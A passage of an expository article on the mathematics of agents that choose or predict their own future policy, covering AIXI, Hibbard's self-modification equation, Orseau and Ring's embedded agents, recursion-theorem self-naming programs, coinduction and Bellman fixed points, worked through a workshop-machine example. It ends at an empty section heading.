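# Agents Defined by Maximising the Value of Their Own Future Policy

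## What it means for an agent to evaluate its own future policy

In the mathematical theory of rational agents, an agent is a rule that turns past experience into a next action, and the theory ranks these rules by the average utility they produce. Most of this work treats the rule as fixed, so nothing that happens to the agent can change it. A smaller literature defines agents that choose both their next action and the rule they will follow afterwards. These agents compare their own possible future behaviours and choose the rule with the highest value. Would such an agent keep the rule it already has?

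The question has a practical origin. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that an agent with versatile actuators can in principle change its own source code, because it is part of the world it acts on. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Both events change the rule that governs the machine's behaviour.

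AIXI, the best-known formal agent, has no way to evaluate its own future policy. Introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, it is an idealised and uncomputable planner that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, observe that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility. They contrast it with a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which future versions of the agent are an ordinary part of the environment. An agent in that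 framework has to work out how its later versions will behave, and leaving its code unchanged is one option among many, treated the same way as a complete redesign.

### Actions, histories and policies

At each time step, the agent takes an **action**, a, and the environment returns a **percept**, e. For a machine in a workshop, the actions might be to work with the old tool, buy a new one, or do nothing, and the percept might be a count of finished parts. The **history**, h, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A **policy**, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history, including histories that the policy would never produce. For example, a policy under which the agent never buys the new tool still specifies what to do after buying it.

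Since the whole history is an input, learning from experience does not count as a change of policy. Everitt and colleagues make the point with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises its estimates of each action as rewards come in. Its behaviour drifts over time, yet a single map from histories to actions describes it from the first step to the last. A change of policy, in the sense that matters here, happens when a different map takes over. (Game theorists have the same objects under other names. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, match the terms: an agent is a player, a policy a strategy, a reward a payoff.)

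The agent also has a belief, ρ, which assigns a probability to each possible next percept given any history and action. The policy supplies the actions and the belief supplies the probabilities of the percepts, so together they determine the probability of every possible future.

### Utility, discounting and value

**Utility**, u, is a number that measures how good the latest step was, given the history up to and including that step. In reinforcement learning it is the reward that arrives with the latest percept, but in the general definition it can also depend on the agent's actions. The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a unit of utility one step away counts as 0.9, and a unit ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

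Discounting keeps an agent's total utility finite even over an endless future. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that when utilities lie between 0 and 1, the maximum total is 1/(1−γ), reached by getting 1 at every step. At γ = 0.9, this is 10. Discounting also limits how much the distant future can matter. If two futures agree for their first n steps, their totals differ by at most γⁿ/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9 everything after the fiftieth step can add at most about 0.05 to a total that could reach 10.

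Two functions carry the rest of the theory. The **value** V(π, h) is the expected discounted utility of following policy π from history h onwards. The **action value** Q(π, h, a) is the expected discounted utility of taking action a first and following π after that. Everitt and colleagues define each through the other:

Q(π, h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

V(π, h) = Q(π, h, π(h))

Here hae is the history h with the new action and percept added, and E is an average over the percepts that might follow, weighted by the agent's belief. Q is the expected utility now plus γ times the value at the next history. V is the Q of the action that the policy takes, or the average of Q over its actions if the policy randomises. Both functions measure delay from the present step, not the start of time, so a promising situation has the same value late in the agent's life as early on.

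V and Q are defined in terms of each other, and this circularity is resolved by finding a **fixed point**, an object that a given operation returns unchanged. Suppose utility is 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. The value v must then satisfy v = 1 + 0.9v. Starting from a guess of 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10. Applying it to 10 gives 10 again, so 10 is the fixed point and the value. When the policy is held fixed, the general recursion determines V in the same way. A later section takes up the harder question of how many solutions an equation has when the policy itself appears on both sides.

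The **argmax** is the set of options that reach the highest value. If three options score 3, 7 and 7, the argmax has two members. If the options are all the numbers smaller than 1, and the largest is best, the argmax is empty, because for each number there is a larger one that is still smaller than 1. If the agent's present policy ties with another policy for the highest value, "pick the best policy" does not determine whether the agent keeps its present policy.

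### A worked example

Take the workshop machine with γ = 0.9. Its old tool earns 1 a step. Buying a new tool takes one step, which earns 0, and from then on the new tool earns 2 a step whenever the machine uses it. (Halving every utility would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without altering any comparison.)

If the machine keeps working with the old tool forever, it collects 1/(1−0.9) = 10. If it buys the new tool and uses it at every later step, the value at the next history is 2/(1−0.9) = 20, and the recursion gives 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it buys the new tool and then idles, it collects 0. Whether buying is the best or the worst thing the machine could do therefore depends entirely on what it does later.

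The same point holds for every entry in the calculation, as three possible later policies show:

| Policy that acts after the present step | Q of working with the old tool now | Q of buying now |
|---|---|---|
| Never buys; uses the new tool if it has one | 10 | 18 |
| Never buys; idles if it has the new tool | 10 | 0 |
| Buys at the first chance, then uses the new tool | 17.2 | 18 |

In the third row, working with the old tool scores 17.2 because it earns 1 now and then 0.9 × 18 from the purchase at the next step. Even this cautious action has no definite value until the later policy is specified. In the first row, a machine that follows the policy never buys, although buying has the higher Q when the machine follows that same policy afterwards.

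Whether the machine should buy the tool also depends on how patient it is. Buying and using the tool is worth 2γ/(1−γ), while keeping the old one is worth 1/(1−γ), so buying is better only when γ is above one half. A γ of 0.9 easily meets that condition, so only the later policy remains in question.

### Choosing the future policy and predicting it

One way to fill the gap is to let the agent choose the policy it will follow next. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines a policy as a map from a history to a pair of an action and the policy that will act next. The agent takes the pair with the highest value. For the workshop machine, the pair "buy, then follow a policy that uses the tool" is worth 18, while "buy, then follow a policy that idles" is worth 0. Because the machine can choose either pair, the idling policy does no harm, and the machine takes the first pair and buys.

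AIXI and its relatives also choose their future policy, though without naming a successor. They plan all their later actions at once, then take the first action in the plan. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define an agent that plans this way even though it also has a self-model, which assigns a probability to each of its possible next actions. To compute what they call its embedded best response, the agent replaces the self-model with a policy to be optimised and searches over all policies for the one with the highest value, so its predictions about its own actions play no part in the planning.

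Alternatively, the agent can **predict** what it will do. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keeps a weighted mixture of policies that it might be running and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. It computes Q for each action assuming that the mixture describes its later behaviour, and it maximises over the present action only. Meulemans and colleagues define a counterpart that they call a one-step planner. Despite its name, this agent counts the whole discounted future, assuming that its later actions will be the ones it forecasts. These two papers multiply all values by 1−γ, so a steady utility of 1 has value 1 instead of 10, but the rankings stay the same. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

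Suppose now that the workshop machine predicts its future policy, with probability p that it will use the new tool at every later step and 1−p that it will idle forever. Buying the tool is then worth 18p, which exceeds the 10 from keeping the old one only if p is above 5/9. At p = 0.5, the machine values the purchase at 9 and keeps the old tool, whereas a machine that chose its successor would buy the new one. The prediction may be wrong, since the machine might use the new tool every time, but it gets no direct evidence of how it would behave with the tool as long as it never buys one.

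Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a case with the same structure, which he credits to a colleague. An agent wants to cross from one island to another and swims very well, but once in the water it could let itself sink. Jumping in is best only if the later self swims. An agent that plans the whole sequence jumps in and swims, but one that is unsure what its later self will do may stay on the shore and never discover that it would have swum.

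Predicting its own actions handicaps an agent in such cases, but it helps in another of Wyeth's examples, where a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI, he writes, "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them", and a robot built that way would keep going back into the dangerous rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from its record that they go wrong there, and stay out. Similarly, if a fault makes the workshop machine idle whenever it holds the new tool, the correct value of buying is 0, not 18. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, because the self-trust that gets the swimmer across would also stop it from accounting for corruption of its own actions.

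The answer to the opening question therefore depends on whether the agent chooses its future policy or predicts it. An agent that chooses its successor keeps its present policy if no available policy has a higher value and it breaks ties in favour of the present one. For an agent that only predicts its future behaviour, and for the learned self-models discussed in later sections, the prediction must match the behaviour that the agent's own maximising then produces.

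## How the next policy is written into the definition

The simplest way to let an agent choose its successor is to make the successor part of the action. Each action then consists of a **world action**, which affects the environment in the usual way, and a specification of the policy that will act at the next step. Several definitions do this, some with the agent choosing at every step and others with someone outside the agent choosing once. They also differ in whether the history records successors as well as world actions, and some versions of the history make the definition inconsistent.

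### Choosing the program from outside

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe an agent whose action includes the code that it proposes to run next. The environment's reply includes the code c that will actually run. (In an earlier companion paper, the environment could read the code but not change it.) The agent's initial code is a piece of text with an argmax inside it. It picks the action a with the highest v(h, a), where

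v(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | ha) · [ w · u(hae) + v(hae, c(hae)) ]

The sum runs over the possible percepts e, and w is a weight for delay. c(hae) is the action the next code takes after the extended history, so if the next code idles, the value is calculated with the agent idling. If the next code is the original one, running it means evaluating the same argmax again, one step later.

A year later, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), moved the argmax out of the agent. Their policies are programs with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computation steps per time step. Each program sees only the latest percept and outputs a world action and the next program, possibly at random. Anything that later steps will need has to go into the text of the next program. The best initial program is

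π* = argmax over π₁ of V(π₁, empty history)

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | latest percept) · Σ ρ(e | ha) · [ γₜ · u(hae) + V(πₜ₊₁, hae) ]

where γₜ is the weight given to step t. The recursion for V contains no maximisation. It follows the chain of programs wherever the chain leads, and the argmax then compares whole chains by their first member. Only finitely many programs fit into the memory, so at least one of them is best. Orseau and Ring note that the definition is uncomputable, although the program it picks out is computable.

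In their final version, which they call space-time-embedded, the agent has no computer of its own. The environment runs the agent's program along with everything else:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

The definition no longer includes the world action, and πₜ now stands for whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at time t. The paper's example is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The initial program is a pattern of cells in a small square, and utility is 1 for as long as one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. The designer picks the starting pattern whose heart will last longest on average. After that, the rules of the grid determine everything, including where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

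Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice. They also say their framework avoids self-reference, because the formula evaluates every program from outside and no program has to evaluate itself. This is true when a designer applies the formula once, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same formula describes the goal of a self-improving system deciding what its next version should be. Such a system has to compare the programs itself, and some of them may be copies of it.

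### Choosing a successor at every step

Hibbard, as described earlier, lets the agent itself pick the best pair of action and successor. In symbols, his policies have the form π : H → A × Π, where H is the set of histories, A the set of world actions and Π the set of policies. In the notation used here, his agent π* satisfies

π*(h) = argmax over pairs (a, π) of Q(π, h, a)

Q(π, h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · Q(π′, hae, a′) ], where (a′, π′) = π(hae)

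This differs from the ordinary recursion only in the prime on π. The policy π picks the next world action a′, and then the successor it chose, π′, takes over. Hibbard's histories record world actions and percepts but not the successors. He lets Π be any set, of programs or anything else, that contains π*. He keeps the same definition in his later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses a name for its next policy instead of the policy itself. The model has a finite set of world actions, a set of percepts, a set P of names, and a map ι that assigns a policy to each name. An action is a pair (a, p) of a world action and a name, and the policy ι(p) acts at the next step. They suggest that the natural choice for P is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s, with a program interpreter as ι. Histories record the names along with the world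 actions and percepts. The agent picks the name before the next percept arrives, so the choice cannot depend on that percept, but the next policy receives it before acting. If P contains a single name, the model reduces to an ordinary agent that cannot change its policy.

A value function for this model has to specify who takes the later actions and whose utility function judges them. Everitt and colleagues define three versions:

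| Value function | Who takes the later actions in the calculation | Whose utility function judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | The present policy, whatever successor the action names | The present one |
| Realistic | The successor that the action names | The present one |
| Hedonistic | The present policy | The future one |

The hedonistic version matters in a second model of theirs, in which the agent picks its next utility function and the next policy is one that is optimal for it. The realistic version is the one that corresponds to Hibbard's recursion:

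Q(h, (a, p)) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(ι(p), h(a, p)e) ]

V(π, h) = Q(h, π(h))

Q no longer needs a policy as an input, because the action already names the next policy. Utility and belief depend only on the **world history**, which is the history with the policy names removed. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption modification-independence. The model overstates the agent's power to modify itself, since it lets the agent switch to any named policy at any time. Tětek and colleagues adopt it for this reason. They want worst-case results, which also apply to agents less able to modify themselves.

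### The agent among the options and the agent in the scores

Hibbard's equation is less circular than it looks because the score of a pair (a, π) depends on what π and its chain of successors would do, regardless of which of those policies is the agent.

The three policies in the earlier table for the workshop machine can serve as candidates. Keeper never buys the new tool but uses it if it has one. Idler never buys the new tool and idles if it has one. Buyer buys the new tool at the first chance and then uses it. Each policy names itself as its successor after every history. Suppose that Π contains only Keeper and Idler. As before, buying scores 18 with Keeper as the successor and 0 with Idler, while working with the old tool scores 10. The equation therefore defines a policy that buys the tool and hands over to Keeper. Keeper and Idler both carry on with the old tool, so this policy is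 not in Π, and Hibbard's condition that Π contain π* fails.

If Π also includes Buyer and this policy, called Delegator, then buying scores 18 with Keeper, Buyer or Delegator as the successor. Buyer and Delegator both choose a top-scoring pair after every history, so Hibbard needs a rule to break the tie: if some top-scoring pair names π* as the successor, π* must choose such a pair. Buyer follows this rule, but Delegator breaks it by handing over to Keeper when it could have named itself for the same score. According to Hibbard, Orseau and Ring's first paper didn't specify how to break ties, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself, does so only after proving that the rewrite is strictly better. Hibbard uses his rule to prove that π* never replaces itself, a result that a later section examines.

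Hibbard's definition is self-referential in two places. It requires the agent to be one of the options, and its tie-breaking rule explicitly refers to the agent.

A self-consistent policy is circular in a different way. Its definition is

π(h) ∈ argmax over a of Q(π, h, a), for every history h

and here the policy appears inside the quantity being maximised. Each policy brings its own scores, like the rows of the earlier table, and has to pick the highest of them. Keeper fails, since it never buys although buying scores higher. Idler passes as long as it has the old tool, because buying scores 0 when Idler acts afterwards. It fails after an off-path history in which it holds the new tool, since using the tool once and then idling earns 2, while idling from the start earns nothing. Buyer passes both tests, with 18 against 17.2 before the purchase and 20 against 18 after it. In Self-AIXI, as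 Wyeth and colleagues define it, the agent's self-model takes the place of π inside Q, so there too the scores depend on the agent.

Every non-modifying solution of Hibbard's equation is self-consistent, because if the pair (a, π*) scores at least as high as every other pair, then a is a best action among those followed by π*. It is harder to say whether every self-consistent policy also solves Hibbard's equation, because self-consistency only requires comparing actions, not successors. The next section takes up this question.

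### Why a policy cannot contain itself

Buyer outputs the pair (buy, Buyer). In ordinary mathematics, the second entry cannot be the policy itself, for two separate reasons.

One is a matter of counting, and it applies when histories record whole policies. Everitt and colleagues give the argument to explain why they need names. Suppose that Π is the set of all rules from histories to actions and that every policy in Π can appear in a history as a chosen successor. Then there are at least as many histories as policies, and

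|Π| = |A × Π|^(number of histories) ≥ 2^|Π| > |Π|

The last step uses Cantor's theorem. A set always has more subsets than members, so Π would have to be larger than itself.

An explicit construction also gives the contradiction. For each policy σ, let h(σ) be a one-step history in which the agent chose σ as its successor. Define a policy δ that, after h(σ), works with the old tool if σ would buy there and buys if σ would not. Since δ is a rule from histories to actions, it belongs to Π, so after h(δ) it would have to act differently from itself.

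This argument does not apply to Hibbard's definition, because his histories contain no policies. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only countably many finite histories, so a set Π as large as the set of real numbers meets the size requirement.

The other reason still applies to his definition. Standard set theory treats a function as a set of input-output pairs, and its axiom of foundation forbids any endless descent from a set to one of its members, then to a member of that member, and so on. If π outputs (a, π), then unpacking π leads to the pair, and unpacking the pair leads back to π, so the descent never ends. It also never ends if the successors are all different. Read literally, then, the requirement that every member of Π be a function from H to A × Π is met only by the empty set, because every policy in a non-empty Π would have a successor in Π and so begin an endless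 descent.

Both problems come from treating the successor as part of the policy, not from the nature of agents. There are two standard ways to avoid this.

### Programs that output their own names

Names solve both problems. A policy that outputs a name contains only a label, so there is no infinite regress. For every name p, the diagonal policy δ differs from ι(p) after the history in which the agent chose p, but this only means that δ has no name. Everitt and colleagues note that some policies will necessarily lack names.

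If we can freely add names to the naming map, it is easy to construct a policy that names itself. Everitt and colleagues start with an ordinary policy that maps world histories to world actions. They then add a new name, p*, for the policy that takes the same world actions and always outputs p* as its successor. But the new name also creates new actions and histories, so the older policies need instructions for histories in which p* occurs.

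If the names are programs, the interpreter already fixes what each one does. A program that names itself must then output its own text or number, and it is not obvious that such a program exists. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that it does. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, who identify each agent with the number of its program, state it as follows. Write φₙ for the function that program n computes. For every computable f that turns any number into another number, there is a number e with

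φₑ = φ_f(e)

That is, program e behaves exactly like the program that f makes out of e.

Any computable rule for choosing world actions can be used to build a self-naming agent. Let f(n) be the program that follows this rule and always outputs n as its successor. The function f is computable because producing f(n) only requires inserting n into a template. The theorem then gives a program e that follows the rule and always outputs e as its successor.

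To prove this, for each n, let d(n) be a program that runs program n on the input n, reads the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on whatever input d(n) has received. We can always write down d(n), even if running it would never finish. Let m be a program that computes f(d(n)) from n, and let e be d(m). Running e first runs m on m, which gives f(d(m)). Since d(m) is e, this result is f(e). The program e then runs f(e) on its own input, so e and f(e) do the same thing.

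The same construction gives Hibbard's tie-breaking rule. Let f(n) be a program that searches for the best pair of action and successor, and breaks ties in favour of pairs whose successor is n. The fixed point of f is a program that breaks ties in favour of itself. This works only if the search terminates, since the recursion theorem provides the self-reference but no way to find a maximum.

A drawback of using names is that two programs can behave identically and still have different names. If a program replaces itself with a faster one that always gives the same outputs, its name changes and it counts as modified. Everitt and colleagues say this kind of change may be beneficial, which is one reason they do not want utility to penalise self-modification as such.

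### Policies as infinite behaviours

The other remedy identifies a policy with everything it would ever do. Its mathematics comes from the study of **Mealy machines**, a standard model of devices with internal states. In each state, an input produces an output and a next state. Rot and Wißmann (2023), in *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures*, write such a machine as a set C of states with a map

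c : C → (O × C)^I

where I is the set of inputs and O the set of outputs. Orseau and Ring's resource-bounded policies have this form when they do not randomise: the input is the latest percept, the output is the world action, and the next state is the next program.

A set with a map of this kind is a **coalgebra**. Coalgebras of one type may include a **final** one, into which every other has exactly one map that preserves outputs and transitions. Rot and Wißmann describe the final coalgebra for Mealy machines. Its members are all the functions f from non-empty finite sequences of inputs to outputs, where f(i₁ … iₖ) is the output at step k. Given a first input i, f outputs f(i). Its successor is the function that gives f(iw) for every later sequence w, which is what f would do from then on.

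On this view, a policy outputs itself when it behaves the same after a step as before it. If the percepts show which tool the machine has, Buyer needs only the latest percept to act, so it is its own successor after every input. A policy that works with the old tool for three steps and then buys is not its own successor. Its successor waits two steps, the next waits one, and the one after that is Buyer. These policies don't violate the axiom of foundation, because each is an ordinary function from finite sequences to outputs and contains no policy. There is a one-to-one correspondence between Π and the set of functions from I to O × Π, but the two sets need not be identical.

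Defining an object by its output and its successor is known as coinduction. It makes "this policy gives a certain output and is then followed by itself" a legitimate definition. A machine with a single state that returns to itself after every input has the same behaviour as exactly one member of the final coalgebra, so exactly one policy fits the description. Game theorists use the method for games that can go on forever. *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using coinduction* (Lescanne, 2009) defines a strategy as either an end point or a combination of an agent, a choice and two further strategies. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (Abramsky and Winschel, 2012) defines the set of strategy profiles directly as a final coalgebra. In one example, it obtains a profile in which one player always stops and the other always continues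 from two simultaneous equations.

Coinduction does not help if histories record whole policies, because the counting argument then rules out even a one-to-one match. Such a definition must still either refer to policies by name or use a smaller class of policies than all possible rules.

### Unfolding a chain of successors

A machine might start with a policy π₁ that names a successor π₂, which names π₃, and so on. Everitt and colleagues show how to reduce this chain to one ordinary policy. π₁ acts on the empty history and gives a world action and a name. The named policy then acts on that action and name together with the first percept, and the process continues. If the policies do not randomise, a world history is compatible with only one sequence of names, so π₁, the naming map and the world history together determine which policy is in force and what it does next. This gives a rule from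 world histories to world actions, which they call the **associated world policy**. The rule may assign any action to a world history that the chain could never produce.

The unfolded policy has the same value as the chain. The probability of a world history is the product of the probabilities of its actions and its percepts. The action probabilities are the same for both by construction, and the percept probabilities are the same because the belief ρ does not depend on names. Utility does not depend on names either, so the expected totals are equal. For example, Delegator buys the tool and hands over to Keeper, which uses the tool at every later step. The resulting actions are exactly those of Buyer, so Delegator and Buyer are both worth 18. A chain of randomising policies can also be unfolded, into a policy that averages over the successors that might be in force, weighted by their probability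 given the world history.

In coalgebra, unfolding is the unique map into the final coalgebra. It sends each state to the input-output behaviour that starts from it. Rot and Wißmann study a learner that sees only the outputs of a black box and has to reconstruct the machine inside. Such a learner can never distinguish two states with the same unfolding.

Conversely, any ordinary policy becomes a non-modifying policy once it has a name, as in the construction with p*. So when every ordinary policy can be named, agents that choose their successors and agents with one fixed policy can produce exactly the same behaviour in the world, provided the fixed policy can be complicated enough, and the best achievable value is the same for both. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly observes that a machine learner that switches between update rules over time still follows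 a single learning procedure that depends on its history.

This equivalence is between the chain and policies that see the whole history. Under tighter limits, changing programs can matter. If one of Orseau and Ring's bounded programs always names itself as its successor, it can react only to the latest percept. When the percepts never change, such a program cannot service its tool on every third step and no others, but three programs that name each other in a circle can. Together they carry out an ordinary policy that counts the steps so far, which no single program of this kind could do without naming a different successor.

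The equivalence also holds only if the environment does not respond to the agent's code. Suppose a customer inspects the workshop machine's program and pays double if its name is Buyer. Buyer and Delegator still take the same world actions, but Buyer now earns more. A rule from world histories to world actions cannot account for the difference because it does not include the program's name.

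## How many solutions the defining equation has

Buyer, the workshop-machine policy that buys the new tool and then uses it, passed the self-consistency test after every history. It is also the machine's best policy. More generally, if the utility function stays fixed, the environment reacts only to the agent's actions and the agent discounts later utility, then every policy that passes the test after every history is optimal. There may be many such policies, but they all have the same value. Without discounting, this guarantee can fail in two ways.

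### One value function

It is easier to count values first and policies afterwards. Let W be a guess at how much utility the agent can still collect after each history. The **Bellman operator**, B, turns one guess into another:

(BW)(h) = max over a of E[ u(hae) + γ · W(hae) ]

The agent picks the best next action on the assumption that W is right about everything afterwards.

For the workshop machine at γ = 0.9, W consists of two numbers, one for the old tool and one for the new. Applying B repeatedly from 0 and 0 gives 1 and 2, then 1.9 and 3.8, then 3.42 and 5.42. Buying becomes the better action only in the third round, when 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 exceeds 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. The guesses keep rising towards 18 and 20, the values found earlier.

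B always behaves like this because it shrinks the distance between guesses. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at every history. For each action, the expressions inside the brackets differ by at most γd, since the utility term is the same in both and averaging cannot widen a gap. Taking the maximum cannot widen it either, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change among them. So after one application of B the guesses differ by at most γd. In the example, the larger of the two errors falls by a tenth each time, from 20 to 18, 16.2 and 14.58.

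B therefore has at most one fixed point. If there were two, B would leave the distance between them unchanged while also shrinking it by a factor of γ, so the distance must be zero. A fixed point also exists, because when B is applied repeatedly, the change in the guess shrinks by a factor of γ each time, so the guesses converge. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, and *CertRL* (2020) has a version of the convergence proof that the proof assistant Coq can check. V* denotes the fixed point.

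The argument needs W to be bounded. Suppose an agent earns utility 1 at every step and discounts by 0.9 per step, so its value is 10. The function 10 + 1/0.9ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far, also satisfies the recursion "1 now plus 0.9 times the value at the next step". Its excess over 10 grows by a ninth at every step but never corresponds to any utility the agent receives. Discounted utilities between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 10, which rules out such solutions, but the recursion alone does not exclude them. In *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018) faced the same issue when they characterised the value of a policy as the only map of a certain kind between a coalgebra and an algebra. They had to include information about bounds in the definition to make the map unique.

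### From single steps to whole policies

Feys and colleagues give a principle, which they call **contraction coinduction**, for comparing V* with a guess W after applying B to W only once. B preserves order, meaning that if one guess is at least as high as another at every history, the same is true after applying B to both. So if BW ≤ W at every history, applying B repeatedly to W gives a sequence that never exceeds W. This sequence converges to V*, so V* ≤ W. Similarly, BW ≥ W implies V* ≥ W.

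The principle also applies to the operator Bπ, which uses the action that policy π prescribes instead of the best one. Its only fixed point is V(π), the value of π at every history.

Now let π be self-consistent at every history. Its action always has the highest Q computed with π acting afterwards, so

V(π, h) = Q(π, h, π(h)) = max over a of Q(π, h, a) = (BV(π))(h)

V(π) is therefore a fixed point of B, and since B has only one, V(π) = V*. No policy σ can do better than π. The best action scores at least as high as the one σ takes, so V(σ) = BσV(σ) ≤ BV(σ), and contraction coinduction then gives V(σ) ≤ V*. So if no change of a single action can improve a policy, no other change can either. Game theorists call this the **one-step deviation principle**, or one-shot deviation principle.

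It follows that a self-consistent policy π in Π also solves Hibbard's equation. A pair of an action and a successor can score at most V*, because every chain of successors unfolds into an ordinary policy, and the pair of π's own action and π itself reaches V*. Since π's successor is itself, it also obeys Hibbard's tie-breaking rule.

The test has to cover every history, including those the policy never produces. Idler is worth 10 when 18 is available, yet it fails the test only in histories it never produces, where it holds the new tool.

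Feys and colleagues use their principle to explain **policy improvement**, a standard method that replaces each action of a policy with the one that has the highest Q. The new policy τ is at least as good as the old policy σ, even though the Q-values assume that σ rather than τ acts afterwards. The choice of actions ensures that BτV(σ) ≥ V(σ), and so V(τ) ≥ V(σ). From Idler, the first round changes only what the machine does with the new tool, which gives Keeper. With Keeper acting afterwards, buying scores 18 against 10, so the second round gives Buyer, and a third round changes nothing.

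Ties are the only source of multiple solutions here. At γ = 0.5, the old tool is worth 2, and so is buying the new one. The machine can buy now, after seven steps or never, and as long as it works in the meantime and uses the new tool once it has it, its total is 2. All these policies are self-consistent. (Uniqueness of the value depends on there being a single utility function: later selves with different preferences can settle into several equilibria with different values.)

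### What small errors cost

Suppose a policy is only nearly self-consistent, so that at some histories another action would score higher, but never by more than ε. In symbols, BV(π) ≤ V(π) + ε. Let c = ε/(1−γ) and take W = V(π) + c as a guess. Adding c to a guess raises the result of B by γc, which gives

BW = BV(π) + γc ≤ V(π) + ε + γc = V(π) + c = W

The middle equality holds because ε = (1−γ)c. By contraction coinduction, V* ≤ V(π) + c, so the policy's value is at most ε/(1−γ) below the best value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.1.

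The bound is tight. If the workshop machine has the new tool but wastes a little material, so that it earns 1.99 a step instead of 2, it loses 0.01 at each step and exactly 0.1 over the whole future. For utilities between 0 and 1, the maximum total is also 1/(1−γ) times the maximum utility per step, so an error of 1% of the maximum at each step reduces the total by at most 1% of the maximum total.

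The same bound holds for an agent that scores its actions with V* instead of its own value and accepts any action within ε of the best. To prove this, let W = V* − c. Applying Bπ to W gives at least W, so V(π) ≥ V* − c.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a learning agent, AIQI, that becomes near-optimal in this way. AIQI has no model of the environment. It predicts its own action values and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. If the predictions become accurate, AIQI maximises its true action value now and at every later step, so its whole policy becomes close to optimal. It doesn't become fully optimal because of approximations, including the random actions it keeps trying at a fixed rate.

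### When no program is best

With finitely many actions, there is always a best next action under V*, and a policy that takes it at every step has value V*. So the set of all policies contains a best one, but the set of all programs does not necessarily contain one.

In one environment, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next bit of a fixed sequence that no program can compute, and the percept then reveals the bit. Every program makes infinitely many mistakes at this task, because adding a list of corrections to a program that made only finitely many would produce a program that computes the sequence. For any program that makes its first mistake at step n, a second program can store the first n bits, guess them correctly, and then guess as the original would have. The second program earns γⁿ⁻¹ more discounted reward than the original.

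Every program is thus worse than some program that stores more bits, so the argmax over programs is empty. Storing n bits guarantees a value of at least 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) at γ = 0.9, so the values come arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it. If Hibbard's Π is the set of programs, his equation has no solution, because no pair of an action and a successor scores highest. The argmax in the definition of self-consistency is never empty, because it ranges over only two actions, and the correct bit always scores higher. The policy that always picks the correct bit is self-consistent and optimal, but it is not a program.

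Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by adding names that need not be programs, and Orseau and Ring avoid it by limiting memory, which leaves finitely many programs to compare. A third option is to accept a program that is almost best. Kim and Lee define the **effective horizon** as the number of steps after which the rest of the future contributes at most a given share of the maximum total. At γ = 0.9 and a share of 1%, it is 44 steps, so a program that stores 44 bits is within 0.1 of the maximum total of 10, which no program can reach.

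### The button

Suppose now that a button pays 1 the first time the agent presses it, and nothing else ever pays. Without discounting, waiting is free, and the value before the press has to satisfy

V = max(1, V)

Every number from 1 upwards is a solution. With γ = 1, B no longer shrinks distances, so nothing forces two solutions together. Values above 1 are easy to reject, since no future pays that much. But the correct value, V = 1, causes trouble too. Pressing scores 1 and waiting also scores 1, because the agent can still press later. A policy that always waits therefore takes a top-scoring action at every step, and it earns 0. (Agents that rely on proofs about their successors can fall into a similar trap, the procrastination paradox.)

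With discounting, the equation is V = max(1, γV), and its only solution is V = 1. Waiting then has value γ, which is less than the value of pressing, 1. But an agent that tolerates small errors can still fail. At γ = 0.9, waiting has value 0.9, so an agent that accepts any action within 0.1 of the best could wait forever and get 0 instead of 1. That loss is the largest the bound allows, 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1. A more patient agent can fail with a smaller tolerance, such as 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

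### Pushing forever

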